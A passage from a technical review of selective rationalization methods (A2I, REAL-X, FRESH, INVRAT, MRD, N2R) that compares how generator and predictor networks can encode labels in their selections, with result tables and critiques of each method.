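3. The predictor becomes less confident about full stops in positive reviews too, so the generator's loss rises.
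4. The generator can lower its loss again by selecting praise that the attacker can't find in negative reviews.

Liu and colleagues' appendix shows where step 3 ends if the generator selects a pattern from every positive review that contains it and the attacker does so from every negative one. Their formula simplifies to

confidence = (1 + s) / 2

where s is the share of positive reviews among all reviews that contain the pattern. The predictor's confidence is thus halfway between certainty and the pattern's true share. For praise that occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, s is 0.94 and the confidence is 0.97. For a full stop, s is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.75.

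Liu and colleagues offer 0.75 as a reassuring minimum for real evidence, but a full stop also reaches 0.75 by the same calculation. The code therefore remains useful under the instruction, but the predictor's loss on it rises from almost zero to 0.42 bits. The loss on the praise is only 0.05 bits, so the generator can reduce the loss by switching from the code to the praise.

### The random-fragment experiment

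The idea for A2I came from an experiment on beer reviews labelled for smell. Liu and colleagues trained a generator only to meet the limits on length and breaks, so it selected about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on the full text. But the full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues infer that the fragments contained little sentiment, and that the predictor trained on them learned from uninformative patterns that the generator's sampling linked to the label.

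Plain overfitting explains the result better. Nothing would have led this generator to select different patterns for the two classes, so any link between uninformative words and labels would have arisen by chance. A fragment of about 14 words is often unique to one review, and a flexible network can memorise which label goes with it. Memorised fragments don't help with new reviews, and the predictor did poorly on the validation set. A real code should also work on new reviews, because the generator would apply the same rule wherever it could infer the label. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor validation accuracy to trivial patterns, which they say make overfitting easier, but that explanation doesn't require the generator to have created the correlation.

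The 58% figure may also understate how much sentiment the fragments contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. Yu and colleagues' predictor for random words reached 74.3%, though on reviews that discussed only appearance.

The experiment shows that high training accuracy is no evidence of a good rationale, but it doesn't show that generators create codes when they train to help the predictor.

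### Attack success and rationale quality

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by training an attacker against the ordinary two-network scheme, without the instruction, and measuring how often its selections made the predictor output the wrong label. The success rate was very high on all three beer datasets. With the instruction, it fell to around 50%, about what random guessing would give.

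They conclude that the ordinary predictor had learned trivial patterns and that the instruction prevented this. The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. Beer reviews discuss several aspects, so an attacker could find real criticism of the taste in a review that praises the smell. The attacker also isn't penalized for breaks in its selection and could drop the "not" from "not bad". A successful attack shows that the predictor accepts selections it shouldn't, but not that these selections are punctuation or other codes.

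The main results measure overlap with human highlights. The table gives F1 scores with about 10% of the words selected. In the two graph datasets, where the rationale is part of a network diagram, about 20% and 31% of the nodes are selected. The "shared encoder" columns use a stronger existing method in which the generator and the predictor process the text with the same network.

| Dataset | Two-network | With A2I | Shared encoder | With A2I |
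|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer: smell | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| Graphs: BA2Motifs | 36.4 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| Graphs: GOODMotif | 43.2 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.1 |

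A2I improved F1 in all 16 comparisons here, and in 12 more on beer reviews with 20% or 30% of the words selected. The text results come from a single random seed, so the smallest gains could be noise. The graph results average five runs, and each gain is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation. But chance is unlikely to produce gains in all 28 comparisons. With BERT as the underlying network, A2I also raised the shared-encoder method's F1 by 2.4 to 7.2 points.

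On the hotel service reviews, accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the rationale. The two-network scheme classified 97.5% of the reviews correctly and A2I 97.0%, but A2I's rationale F1 was almost 14 points higher.

### When a text supports both labels

If the text contains real evidence for the other label, a rival generator can select that evidence instead of using a code. In one beer review with a positive appearance label, Chang and colleagues' factual generator selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". Their counterfactual generator selected "really light body like water", which criticizes how the beer feels in the mouth rather than its appearance.

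Liu and colleagues argue that their method benefits from such cases. If the attacker selects criticism of the taste from a review with a positive appearance label, the predictor learns from the instruction that taste is irrelevant to appearance. They also expect the attacker to select weak criticism from reviews with strong praise, which would train the predictor to rely on strong statements.

The harder case is a conflict within one aspect, such as a review that praises a beer's golden colour but complains that it has no head. Liu and colleagues assume that evidence for a label occurs at least as often in texts with that label as in the others. If "no head" occurs in 30% of negative appearance reviews and 10% of positive ones, the predictor's confidence in "negative" settles at 0.88, so the phrase remains useful. But the rationale for this positive review would probably include only the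 golden colour and omit the complaint, whereas the class-wise game would show both.

In the Merlin-Arthur game, if Arthur accepts the complaint "no head" as evidence for "negative", Morgana can select it from the 10% of positive reviews that contain it, which makes the soundness error at least 10%. If Arthur outputs "Don't know" instead, it can no longer classify negative reviews in which that complaint is the only evidence. The bound is therefore strongest for tasks in which a short selection can determine the label, and weaker for reviews in which the writer weighs good points against bad.

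## The view that the judge must be trained apart from the generator

An opponent makes a code less useful, but the judge still trains on the helpful generator's selections and can adapt to them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, argue that this joint training causes the problem and that no length penalty can fix it. They instead train the judge on randomly masked inputs and never on the generator's selections, so it can't learn which selections the generator makes for which label.

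### What joint training rewards

Their first lemma applies when the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features. It shows that if the generator and predictor are trained together under any penalty that grows with the number of selected features, the generator selects at most one feature from each input at the optimum.

The proof is a counting argument. An input with D features has D + 1 masks that select at most one feature, namely the empty mask and one for each feature. If there are K ≤ D classes, the generator can work out the class from the full input and give each class its own mask. The predictor can then infer the class from the mask alone, whatever the selected feature's value. Since prediction is already perfect, selecting a second feature would only increase the penalty.

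A 145-word beer review has 146 masks that select at most one word, and the generator needs only two to signal the label in a two-class task. It could select the first word of every negative review and nothing from the positive ones. This code selects half a word per review on average. A phrase that gives real evidence for the label is longer, so increasing the penalty per word favors the code even more. Requiring longer rationales doesn't help either, because there are about 498 million ways to choose five words out of 145.

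A further lemma covers labels that the input doesn't fully determine. Each mask can then stand for a set of class probabilities, such as 70% positive and 30% negative. An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 possible masks with two pixels or fewer, enough to encode the generator's uncertainty in fine detail.

The second main lemma concerns features that matter only because they decide which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call them control flow features, and give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart show how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A generator can use the troponin result to choose between the two images and then leave troponin out of the explanation, because the predictor infers the result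 from which image it receives.

Omitting troponin makes the selection one feature shorter without making the prediction worse, so the optimum omits it for every patient, even though it affected every prediction. (The lemma requires each branch to use a different set of features, since otherwise the selection wouldn't identify the branch.) This omission would be harder for a doctor to notice than a highlighted full stop, because the selected image is real evidence.

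### A predictor that never trains on the generator's selections

The remedy, REAL-X, gives the two networks separate objectives:

predictor: maximise E[log q(y | x masked by r)]

generator: maximise E[log q(y | x masked by s) − λ × (features selected by s)]

Here q is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label y, r is a random mask that includes each feature with probability one half, and s is the generator's mask. In joint training, both networks would maximise the second expression. Each round of REAL-X goes as follows:

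1. Draw a batch of inputs and labels.
2. For each input, draw a random mask r by flipping a fair coin for every feature, and draw a mask s from the generator.
3. Update the predictor to give the true label a higher probability under r.
4. With the predictor fixed, update the generator to give the true label a higher probability under s, less the penalty.

The last step uses a version of REINFORCE that reduces gradient noise with a soft mask. Training the predictor fully before starting on the generator gave almost identical results.

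The random mask doesn't depend on the input, so it carries no information about the label. Under random masks, an opening "the" appears about equally often in positive and negative reviews, and the predictor learns to give each class a probability of about 50% when it receives only that word. So the generator gains nothing by selecting "the" only in negative reviews. Adding a comma to real evidence doesn't help either, and it incurs the penalty λ.

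EVAL-X is a separate network that evaluates any method's selections and is trained with the same objective as REAL-X's predictor. Jethani and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, it gives the true probability of the label given any subset of features. They contrast it with two common checks. The first passes the masked input to a classifier trained only on complete inputs, whose output may be unreliable because the masked input is unlike its training data. The second trains a new classifier on the masked inputs, but this classifier can learn the same code as the original predictor.

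### Digits, synthetic data and X-rays

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with three methods that train both networks together. L2X fixes the number of selected features in advance. INVASE penalizes each selected feature, as does BASE-X, a control they built with the same penalty and gradient method as REAL-X. For MNIST digits, they chose the setting of each method that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% achieved by a network given the full image.

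| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. Its accuracy under EVAL-X was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so almost all the information was in the pixel's location. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting few pixels or none.

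The comparison favours REAL-X in two ways. Its generator trains against the same kind of model that EVAL-X uses to grade it, and the methods didn't select equal numbers of pixels. But the gap of almost 30 points between REAL-X and BASE-X is hard to explain without the change in how the predictor trains.

Jethani and colleagues tested the second lemma on three synthetic datasets. Each input had eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determined which group of the others influenced the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh number every time on all three datasets, while the jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. Under the lemma, they should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a fixed selection budget that was larger than needed. Random-mask training led REAL-X to select more irrelevant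 features on the first dataset, where they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for BASE-X.

These tests also show that a predictor's own score can be misleading. With their own predictors, INVASE had an AUROC of 0.803 on the first dataset and REAL-X had 0.782. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one.) Under EVAL-X, INVASE fell to 0.740 and REAL-X only to 0.774.

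The third test used chest X-rays, half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. A network that received the whole image classified 78.0% correctly. L2X reached 75.0% and BASE-X 74.3% with their own predictors, but only 54.0% and 51.7% under EVAL-X, little better than guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays, shown in random order, by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis, with ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

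The radiologists preferred REAL-X's selections almost every time, and in the printed examples these follow the margins of the heart, where a doctor would look. Their ranking is evidence of plausibility and is consistent with the claim that the other methods used codes, since a code need not follow the outline of the heart. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best selection was good enough for a diagnosis, and a method that highlighted more of the image would have had an advantage.

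### Separate stages for text

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) had already separated the networks for text in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, mainly because joint training was unstable. Their system, FRESH, works in three stages:

1. A "support" model learns to classify full texts, and a scoring method assigns each word an importance, for example from the model's attention weights or gradients.
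2. An extractor selects the highest-scoring words, or the passage of fixed length with the highest total.
3. A new classifier trains on the extracted words alone.

The extractor gets no feedback from the final classifier, so training can't produce a code shared by the two. The importance scores don't need to be faithful to the support model, because FRESH uses them only to choose the text the final classifier receives.

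The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, for the better variant of each method. All the systems use BERT or a closely related model. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains single sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news items classified by topic.

| Dataset | Share of text selected | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
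| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH was also far more stable. Across five random seeds on the Stanford sentences, its attention version scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the 2016 method ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Part of FRESH's lead comes from how Jain and colleagues set up the comparison. The jointly trained systems tended to select the whole text or nothing, so their selections had to be cut to the required length at test time, and their predictors hadn't been trained on selections cut this way.

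High accuracy doesn't show that the extractor found the best evidence. Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess the sentiment of 100 film reviews from extracted passages. The workers were right for 92% of FRESH's passages, but also for 84% of randomly chosen passages of the same length. Each passage was 30% of a review, or about 220 words, and almost any passage that long reveals the sentiment.

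FRESH removes the incentive to create a code, but the final classifier can still learn one that arises by accident, because it trains on the extractor's selections. Suppose some reviews compare two films, and only the title says which one is under review. The support model reads the title, and the extractor might then select only the adjective for the right film. The final classifier does well, but the rationale hides the title's role, just as the selected image hid troponin. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove that attention can produce such selections by constructing a classifier that predicts as well as possible and puts its highest attention weight on one of two features, depending on a third feature that is never selected. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't readily explain why the extractor chose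 a particular rationale.

### Disrupting the code during joint training

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* trains the generator and predictor jointly but adds noise to disrupt communication between them. The method replaces some of the generator's selected words with random ones before passing the selection to the predictor. Words with low TF-IDF scores, which are common across the collection and so carry little information about a particular text, are the most likely to be replaced. The replacements also tend to be uninformative words, so that they don't suggest a false label. The method adds no noise at test time.

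Commas and full stops therefore become unreliable signals, while distinctive words mostly get through. The researchers tested this on a new benchmark because the beer reviews had been withdrawn at BeerAdvocate's request. The benchmark has 40,000 IMDB reviews for training and 2,000 annotated ERASER reviews for testing. When the generator's BERT weights were trained, noise raised accuracy from 82.4% to 87.9% and token F1 from 27.6 to 33.3. When they were fixed, F1 rose only from 30.0 to 30.5.

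Without noise, the more flexible generator agreed less with the human highlights than the restricted one, as one would expect if it were better at developing codes. Unstable training could also explain part of this, since the flexible generator's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across five runs without noise, compared with 1.8 points with noise. The method doesn't improve accuracy on every dataset. On FEVER, F1 rose from 36.7 to 39.5, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%. The method also sometimes leaves out common words that belong to the evidence, such as "film".

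Noise makes a code less reliable but still possible. For film reviews, the average chance of replacement is 20% per word. If a comma has a 30% chance, three commas used as a signal are all replaced in only 2.7% of cases, so a generator that can select extra words can repeat the signal. The noise also leaves the mask unchanged. The predictor can still tell which positions the generator selected, so the first-word/last-word code would still work.

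*Hide&Seek* masks unselected features with values drawn at random from the data instead of zeros, so the predictor can't easily tell which values are real. Leakage would be impossible if the replacements followed the true distribution of the missing features given the selected ones. That distribution is hard to model, so the method draws each feature separately. A predictor could in principle recognise unlikely combinations of values, but the experiments showed no sign of this, even with highly correlated features. Text would be harder, because random words around a selected phrase rarely form a plausible sentence.

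### What counts as encoding

The examples so far range from full stops to a choice between two medical images. Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers all of them. A selection method encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

p(label | selected values, the method chose this mask) ≠ p(label | selected values)

They illustrate it with a method that selects a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when a cold is likely. A patient's height doesn't help predict pneumonia, but knowing that the method selected height is almost all a reader needs to predict it. For a method that doesn't encode, the two probabilities are equal, and a reader can judge the evidence from the selected values alone.

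*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) uses essentially the same condition and calls its violation "label leakage". It also rules out "feature leakage", in which the choice of mask reveals the values of unselected features. Its example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum. The method selects the first feature when both are 1, the second when exactly one is 1, and nothing when both are 0. The predictor's input is then different in each of the four cases, so the predictor can recover the label and both features, even though it receives only three of the eight feature values across those cases.

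The two definitions differ on harmless dependence. For example, a method might choose between two features according to the sign of a third that is pure noise. Its choice then reveals that sign but nothing about the label. Puli and colleagues don't count this as encoding, but Oosterhuis and colleagues count it as feature leakage. The latter prove that a method avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of choosing a mask depends only on the values that the mask selects.

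This requirement is strict for text. Suppose a generator selects "decent head" only when a beer review contains no stronger praise or criticism. The phrase is real evidence, but selecting it also reveals that the rest of the review contains nothing stronger, so the generator leaks information. Oosterhuis and colleagues found no existing method that met their condition, and they say that REAL-X helps but does not address the underlying problem.

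Their own method, SUWR, starts with an empty mask and decides at each step, from the features it has already selected, whether to stop or which features to add. It can't remove a feature later. Together, these rules guarantee no leakage, but every feature the method uses ends up in the explanation. Applied to reviews, it would have to start with the same choice of positions for every review, and a long search for the evidence would produce a long rationale.

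### Why EVAL-X is only a partial test

Puli and colleagues prove that any selection method with the best possible EVAL-X score is free of encoding. But a method under a tight length limit usually can't reach that score, and among methods that fall short of it, one that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't.

They show this with three fair coins, a, b and c. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is 1, and b 90% of the time when c is 0. Coin c plays the role of troponin. The scores below are the average log-probabilities, in nats, that a perfectly trained EVAL-X would give to the true label.

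| Selection | Score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| c, together with whichever of a and b matters | −0.33 | No |
| Only whichever of a and b matters | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always a | −0.61 | No |
| Always c | −0.69 | No |

If the explanation may contain only one feature, the second row has the best possible score. REAL-X maximises this score, so it learns to encode. In a simulation of this kind, REAL-X under a one-feature limit matched the encoding selection on at least 80% of inputs. Puli and colleagues then built images from four patches, in which a colour determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it chose the relevant animal and omitted the colour in every image. REAL-X therefore selected the control flow features every time in the earlier synthetic tests only because the penalty was weak enough to let it include them.

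The predictor in this example hasn't learned the code. Given a = 1 and nothing else, it assigns the matching label a probability of 70%, which is correct for a randomly chosen input. But the generator shows a only when a matters, so the prediction is right 90% of the time. Training the predictor separately keeps it from using the hidden coin, but the generator can still use it. Accuracy under EVAL-X would be 90%, which wouldn't reveal the problem.

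A critic that reads the complement would also miss this code. Puli and colleagues prove that the unselected coins carry no information about the label, even if the mask is visible. A rival selector would do better because it could select the irrelevant coin, which points to the wrong label whenever a and b differ and the label matches the relevant coin.

A generator can also pick misleading evidence that looks genuine. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the word "terrible" describes the day, but it suggests a negative review more strongly than "not great" does. A generator that has recognised the review as negative can therefore score well by selecting "terrible". In the image test, a method that chose patches in this way scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, well above the −0.61 scored by a method that always selected the same patch and didn't encode.

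Puli and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × E[I(label; whether the method chose this mask | selected values)]

The second term is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. For a large enough α, every method that encodes gets a lower score than every method that doesn't. With α = 20, the misleading selections' scores fell to −1.30 on the images, while the constant selection's score stayed at −0.61.

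Oddly, this ordering also ranks a method that always selects the same useless patch above one that selects strong evidence with a slight leak. The new term is also hard to compute for text because it requires a model of how likely the generator was to choose a given mask, and with hundreds of millions of possible masks, most selections never recur.

### What a separate judge costs

A predictor trained on random masks and true labels learns how the data relate to the label. A finished classifier may rely on a brewery's name that has no real connection with quality, but REAL-X's training would not reward selecting that name. Jethani et al. and Puli et al. both point out that one can explain the classifier by training on its outputs instead of the true labels. Even then, the explanation depends on a second network that approximates the classifier on incomplete inputs.

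That network has a much harder task than an ordinary predictor because it must make predictions from every possible subset of the features. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on their synthetic data by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of eleven features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models, for example 0.774 against 0.798 for REAL-X's selections on the first dataset. Under the separate models, REAL-X still ranked first on all three datasets, but L2X and INVASE swapped ranks on the first.

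Eleven features are an easy test of random masking. Flipping a fair coin for each word of a 145-word review keeps about 72 words on average, with a standard deviation of six. The probability of keeping 15 words or fewer, the length of a typical rationale, is about 10⁻²⁴. The proof that EVAL-X is correct at the optimum gives every mask equal weight, but training would practically never include a mask as short as those EVAL-X has to judge. It would also practically never include a mask that keeps a single MNIST pixel, although L2X's low score there is still believable, because one background pixel carries little information about a digit. Puli and colleagues reduce the mismatch by drawing the random masks from those the generator is allowed to choose.

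Errors in the judge can also bring codes back. Puli and colleagues give an example in which two features determine the label and two others are pure noise. A badly fitted judge treats the first noise feature as proof of one class and the second as proof of the other. A generator that has learned to predict the label can then select the matching noise feature and get a perfect score. REAL-X's generator trains against one particular predictor, so it can learn to exploit such errors. This may partly explain why REAL-X's accuracy on MNIST fell from 93.8% with its own predictor to 86.7% under EVAL-X, even though the predictor and EVAL-X had the same training objective.

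## The view that predictive information is the wrong target

Training the judge separately from the generator changes which model measures the information in a rationale, but the generator is still trained to select the words that best predict the label. Researchers call this goal the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. Some reject it, arguing that the most predictive words may only occur alongside the evidence rather than be part of it, and that MMI gives little reward for finding the rest of the evidence once a selection predicts the label well.

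### When a correlate predicts as well as the evidence

Chang, Zhang and colleagues raised the first objection in *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), a year after the same four researchers proposed the class-wise game. *Invariant Rationalization* discusses a beer review with a positive smell rating. The review describes the smell, then the palate, and ends with an overall verdict. All three passages predict the smell rating, but only the description of the smell explains it. These correlations exist in the data, so an opponent that removes the selector's own codes does not remove them.

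Their model reduces each passage to a favourable or unfavourable value:

- The smell description influences the label and agrees with it 90% of the time.
- The label influences the overall verdict, which also agrees with it 90% of the time.
- The palate description has no direct link to the label. It matches the other two passages when they agree and is a coin flip when they don't.

The other two passages both match the label in 81% of reviews, and only one of them matches it in 18%. The palate description therefore matches the label in 81% + 9% = 90% of reviews. Each passage carries 0.53 bits of information about the label, so MMI does not favor the smell description.

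To separate them, Chang and colleagues group the training texts by "environment", such as the beer's brand. They assume that brands differ in how often the smell is good, but that the link between the smell description and the label is the same for every brand. Suppose the smell description is favourable in 50% of reviews for brand A and 60% for brand B. The table shows how often the label agrees with a passage when the passage is favourable and when it is unfavourable.

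| Passage | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| Overall verdict | 90% / 90% | 92.6% / 86.7% |
| Palate | 90% / 90% | 91.2% / 88.3% |

The invariance condition is H(Y|R,E) = H(Y|R), where E is the environment. Once a reader knows the rationale, learning the brand must not help predict the label.

The system, INVRAT, enforces this with two predictors. One receives the rationale alone, and the other receives the rationale and the environment. The environment-aware predictor is the critic, and its reward is predicting the label well. The generator minimises

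L_plain + λ × max(L_plain − L_env, 0)

where L_plain and L_env are the two predictors' losses. If the generator selects the overall verdict, the critic can adjust its prediction to the brand and gain an advantage, which the generator pays for.

If the two brands are equally common, the advantage in this example is less than 0.002 bits, which would be hard to distinguish from training noise. Invariance alone also doesn't exclude the verdict. Someone who has read both the smell description and the verdict learns nothing more from the brand, so the pair satisfies the invariance condition, and it carries 0.74 bits instead of 0.53. To exclude the verdict, the system needs a length limit or environments in which reviewers turn ratings into verdicts differently.

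Chang and colleagues prove that the smell description is the safest choice under their model. They imagine an adversary that chooses the test environment to make a trained predictor perform as badly as possible. The adversary can make the palate and verdict uninformative, but it can't change the link between the smell description and the label.

### Tests of INVRAT

In a controlled test, Chang and colleagues added commas and full stops to film reviews. The added mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test data. The two-network scheme selected the added mark in 78% of test reviews and classified 72% correctly. INVRAT never selected it and classified 87% correctly. Chang and colleagues left the complement critic out of this comparison because it would make the generator select every added mark.

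The beer test was closer to a real problem. They trained on the reviews whose aspect ratings were most strongly correlated, and made two environments, one with stronger correlation than the other. Each system selected one 20-word passage. The table gives F1 against the human annotations.

| Aspect | Two-network | With complement critic | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
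| Smell | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

For appearance, the system with the complement critic was slightly more accurate than INVRAT on the validation reviews (82.6% against 81.3%), although its rationales overlapped far less with the right passage. The gap in overlap was sometimes smaller, and for smell, the complement critic's ten-word rationales overlapped marginally more than INVRAT's.

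Chang and colleagues concede that a selection full of correlates may still be faithful to what a model does. INVRAT is meant to explain the label, not an existing classifier.

### Treating correlates as noise

INVRAT needs data divided into environments. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) object that dividing the data well requires knowing the correlates the researcher is trying to exclude. They also object to any method that adds a penalty to MMI. If the penalty is too weak, a correlate still scores better than a meaningless word. If it is too strong, it outweighs the prediction loss, and meaningless words can compete with the evidence.

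Their own criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), depends only on the complement, not on how well the rationale predicts. They assume that a brand's reputation is linked to both the look and the taste of a beer, and that the appearance label depends on the text only through the description of the look. In their numerical example, the taste passage predicts the appearance label 75.6% of the time but adds nothing once the description of the look is known. Deleting the taste passage from the full text therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, as deleting a meaningless word would, whereas deleting the description of the look changes it.

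The generator accordingly maximises

E[KL(p(Y|X) ‖ p(Y|C))]

where X is the full text and C the complement. In the example, this is zero for the taste passage and 0.33 bits for the description of the look. A single predictor learns to classify both full texts and complements. With the predictor fixed, the generator then selects words, within the usual limits on length and breaks, so that the two predictions differ as much as possible.

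The change is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The average of this divergence is H(Y|C) − H(Y|X), and the dataset fixes H(Y|X), so the generator maximises the uncertainty about the label that remains given the complement. This is the comprehensiveness requirement without the reward for sufficiency. The average divergence is also the mutual information between the rationale and the label, given the complement.

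Without the other reward, no network learns to classify from the rationale, so putting a code into it doesn't increase the generator's reward. But this also means that no prediction depends on the rationale alone, so MRD lacks the guarantee that a hard mask provides.

Correlates also count as noise only while the evidence is still in the complement. Once the generator has selected the description of the look, the taste passage is the most informative text left, at 0.20 bits, and a generator that can select more words will select it next. MRD would also not exclude the overall verdict in Chang and colleagues' model, because the verdict in that model depends directly on the label and adds information even when the smell description is known.

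The table gives F1 with about 10% of the words selected, averaged over five runs. MCD, an earlier criterion, selects words that give the same prediction as the full text.

| Dataset | Two-network | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Beer: smell | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer: palate | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel: location | 51.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel: service | 43.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
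| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

MRD beats both in every row, but its lead over MCD is large only on palate. The two-network score for smell has a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so some of its runs probably failed completely. The noise-injection method scored 37.6 on cleanliness, slightly better than MRD.

Liu and colleagues also list INVRAT, with F1 scores of 36.2, 40.1 and 39.5 on the three beer aspects, all below the two-network scheme's. But they copied these numbers from another paper, and when both methods used BERT, INVRAT did better than the two-network scheme on appearance and smell. INVRAT's large lead in the original experiments came from training data chosen for strong correlations, and that lead may not hold elsewhere.

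Both causal models simplify how these labels arise. The same drinker writes the review and gives the rating, and the drinker's opinion of the beer causes both, so the text doesn't cause the label. "Causal" evidence here means the passage about the rated aspect, which is why a rationale can be tested by its overlap with the annotators' marks.

### Information saturates

The second objection applies even when every predictive word is real evidence. Suppose a review contains two clues, each of which agrees with the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. One clue carries 0.53 bits. With both, there are two cases:

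- In 82% of reviews the clues agree, and the label follows them 98.8% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.095 bits.
- In 18% of reviews they disagree, and the uncertainty is a full bit.

The average uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.26 bits, so the pair carries 0.74 bits and the second clue adds only 0.21. A third clue of the same kind would add 0.12. The second clue doesn't improve accuracy, which stays at 90%. Both clues are right 81% of the time, and the predictor has to guess in the 18% of cases where they disagree, which adds another 9%.

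MRD reverses this order. Deleting one of the two clues raises the uncertainty by 0.21 bits, and deleting the other raises it by 0.53. If each clue determined the label completely, deleting just one would change nothing, and the generator would get no signal until it selected both.

In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) show the saturation in a trained network. They took the passages that annotators had marked in beer reviews, replaced some of the words with random words from elsewhere in the same review, and gave the result to a predictor from the two-network scheme. As they kept more of the marked words, accuracy rose and the loss fell, quickly up to about 60% and slowly after that. So a generator that has found most of the evidence gets only a weak gradient towards the rest.

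Information doesn't always saturate. For example, a reader learns more from "not" and "bad" together than the sum of what they learn from each word alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality can hold in either direction.

### Scoring a selection by its norm

Their alternative, N2R ("norm to rationale"), scores a selection by the vector that the predictor computes from it just before the final layer. The norm is the length of that vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two networks have separate losses and train in turn:

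generator's loss = −log ‖encoder(R)‖

predictor's loss = −log p(true label | R)

Here the encoder is the part of the predictor that produces the vector. The generator's loss also includes the usual penalties on length and breaks, but it doesn't contain the label.

The argument for the norm starts from the weight matrices of trained networks, which often have low rank. Such a matrix preserves only some directions in its input and maps everything perpendicular to them to zero. Liu and colleagues give the example of a matrix with the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which maps the input (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), whose norm is 1.73, and the input (0, 0, 0, 1) to zeros. They reason that training aligns the matrix with the features the network has learned to use, so words with those features produce a large norm, while other words behave like random noise and produce a norm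 near zero.

They support the last step with a theorem that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The theorem isn't enough unless the matrix also has low rank. A random vector of length 1 in 200 dimensions has a dot product of about 0.07 with any given direction, but if the matrix responds to 200 perpendicular directions, the squares of these products add up to 200 × 0.005 = 1 and the vector doesn't shrink at all. With ten such directions, its length falls to about 0.22.

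If every part of the evidence contributes equally, the norm grows in proportion to the share of the evidence selected, so it doesn't saturate. Liu and colleagues admit that this assumption may not hold, and in the word-replacement experiment the norm grew faster as more of the marked words were in place.

The table shows F1 with about 15% of the words selected. In the last column, the generator's loss includes both the norm and the prediction loss.

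| Dataset | Two-network | A2I | N2R | N2R with prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer: smell | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel: service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

N2R also did better than the two-network scheme on graphs (40.2 against 36.4) and on photographs of land birds and waterbirds (49.1 against 35.0). In one photograph, the two-network scheme selected mostly water, while N2R selected the whole bird.

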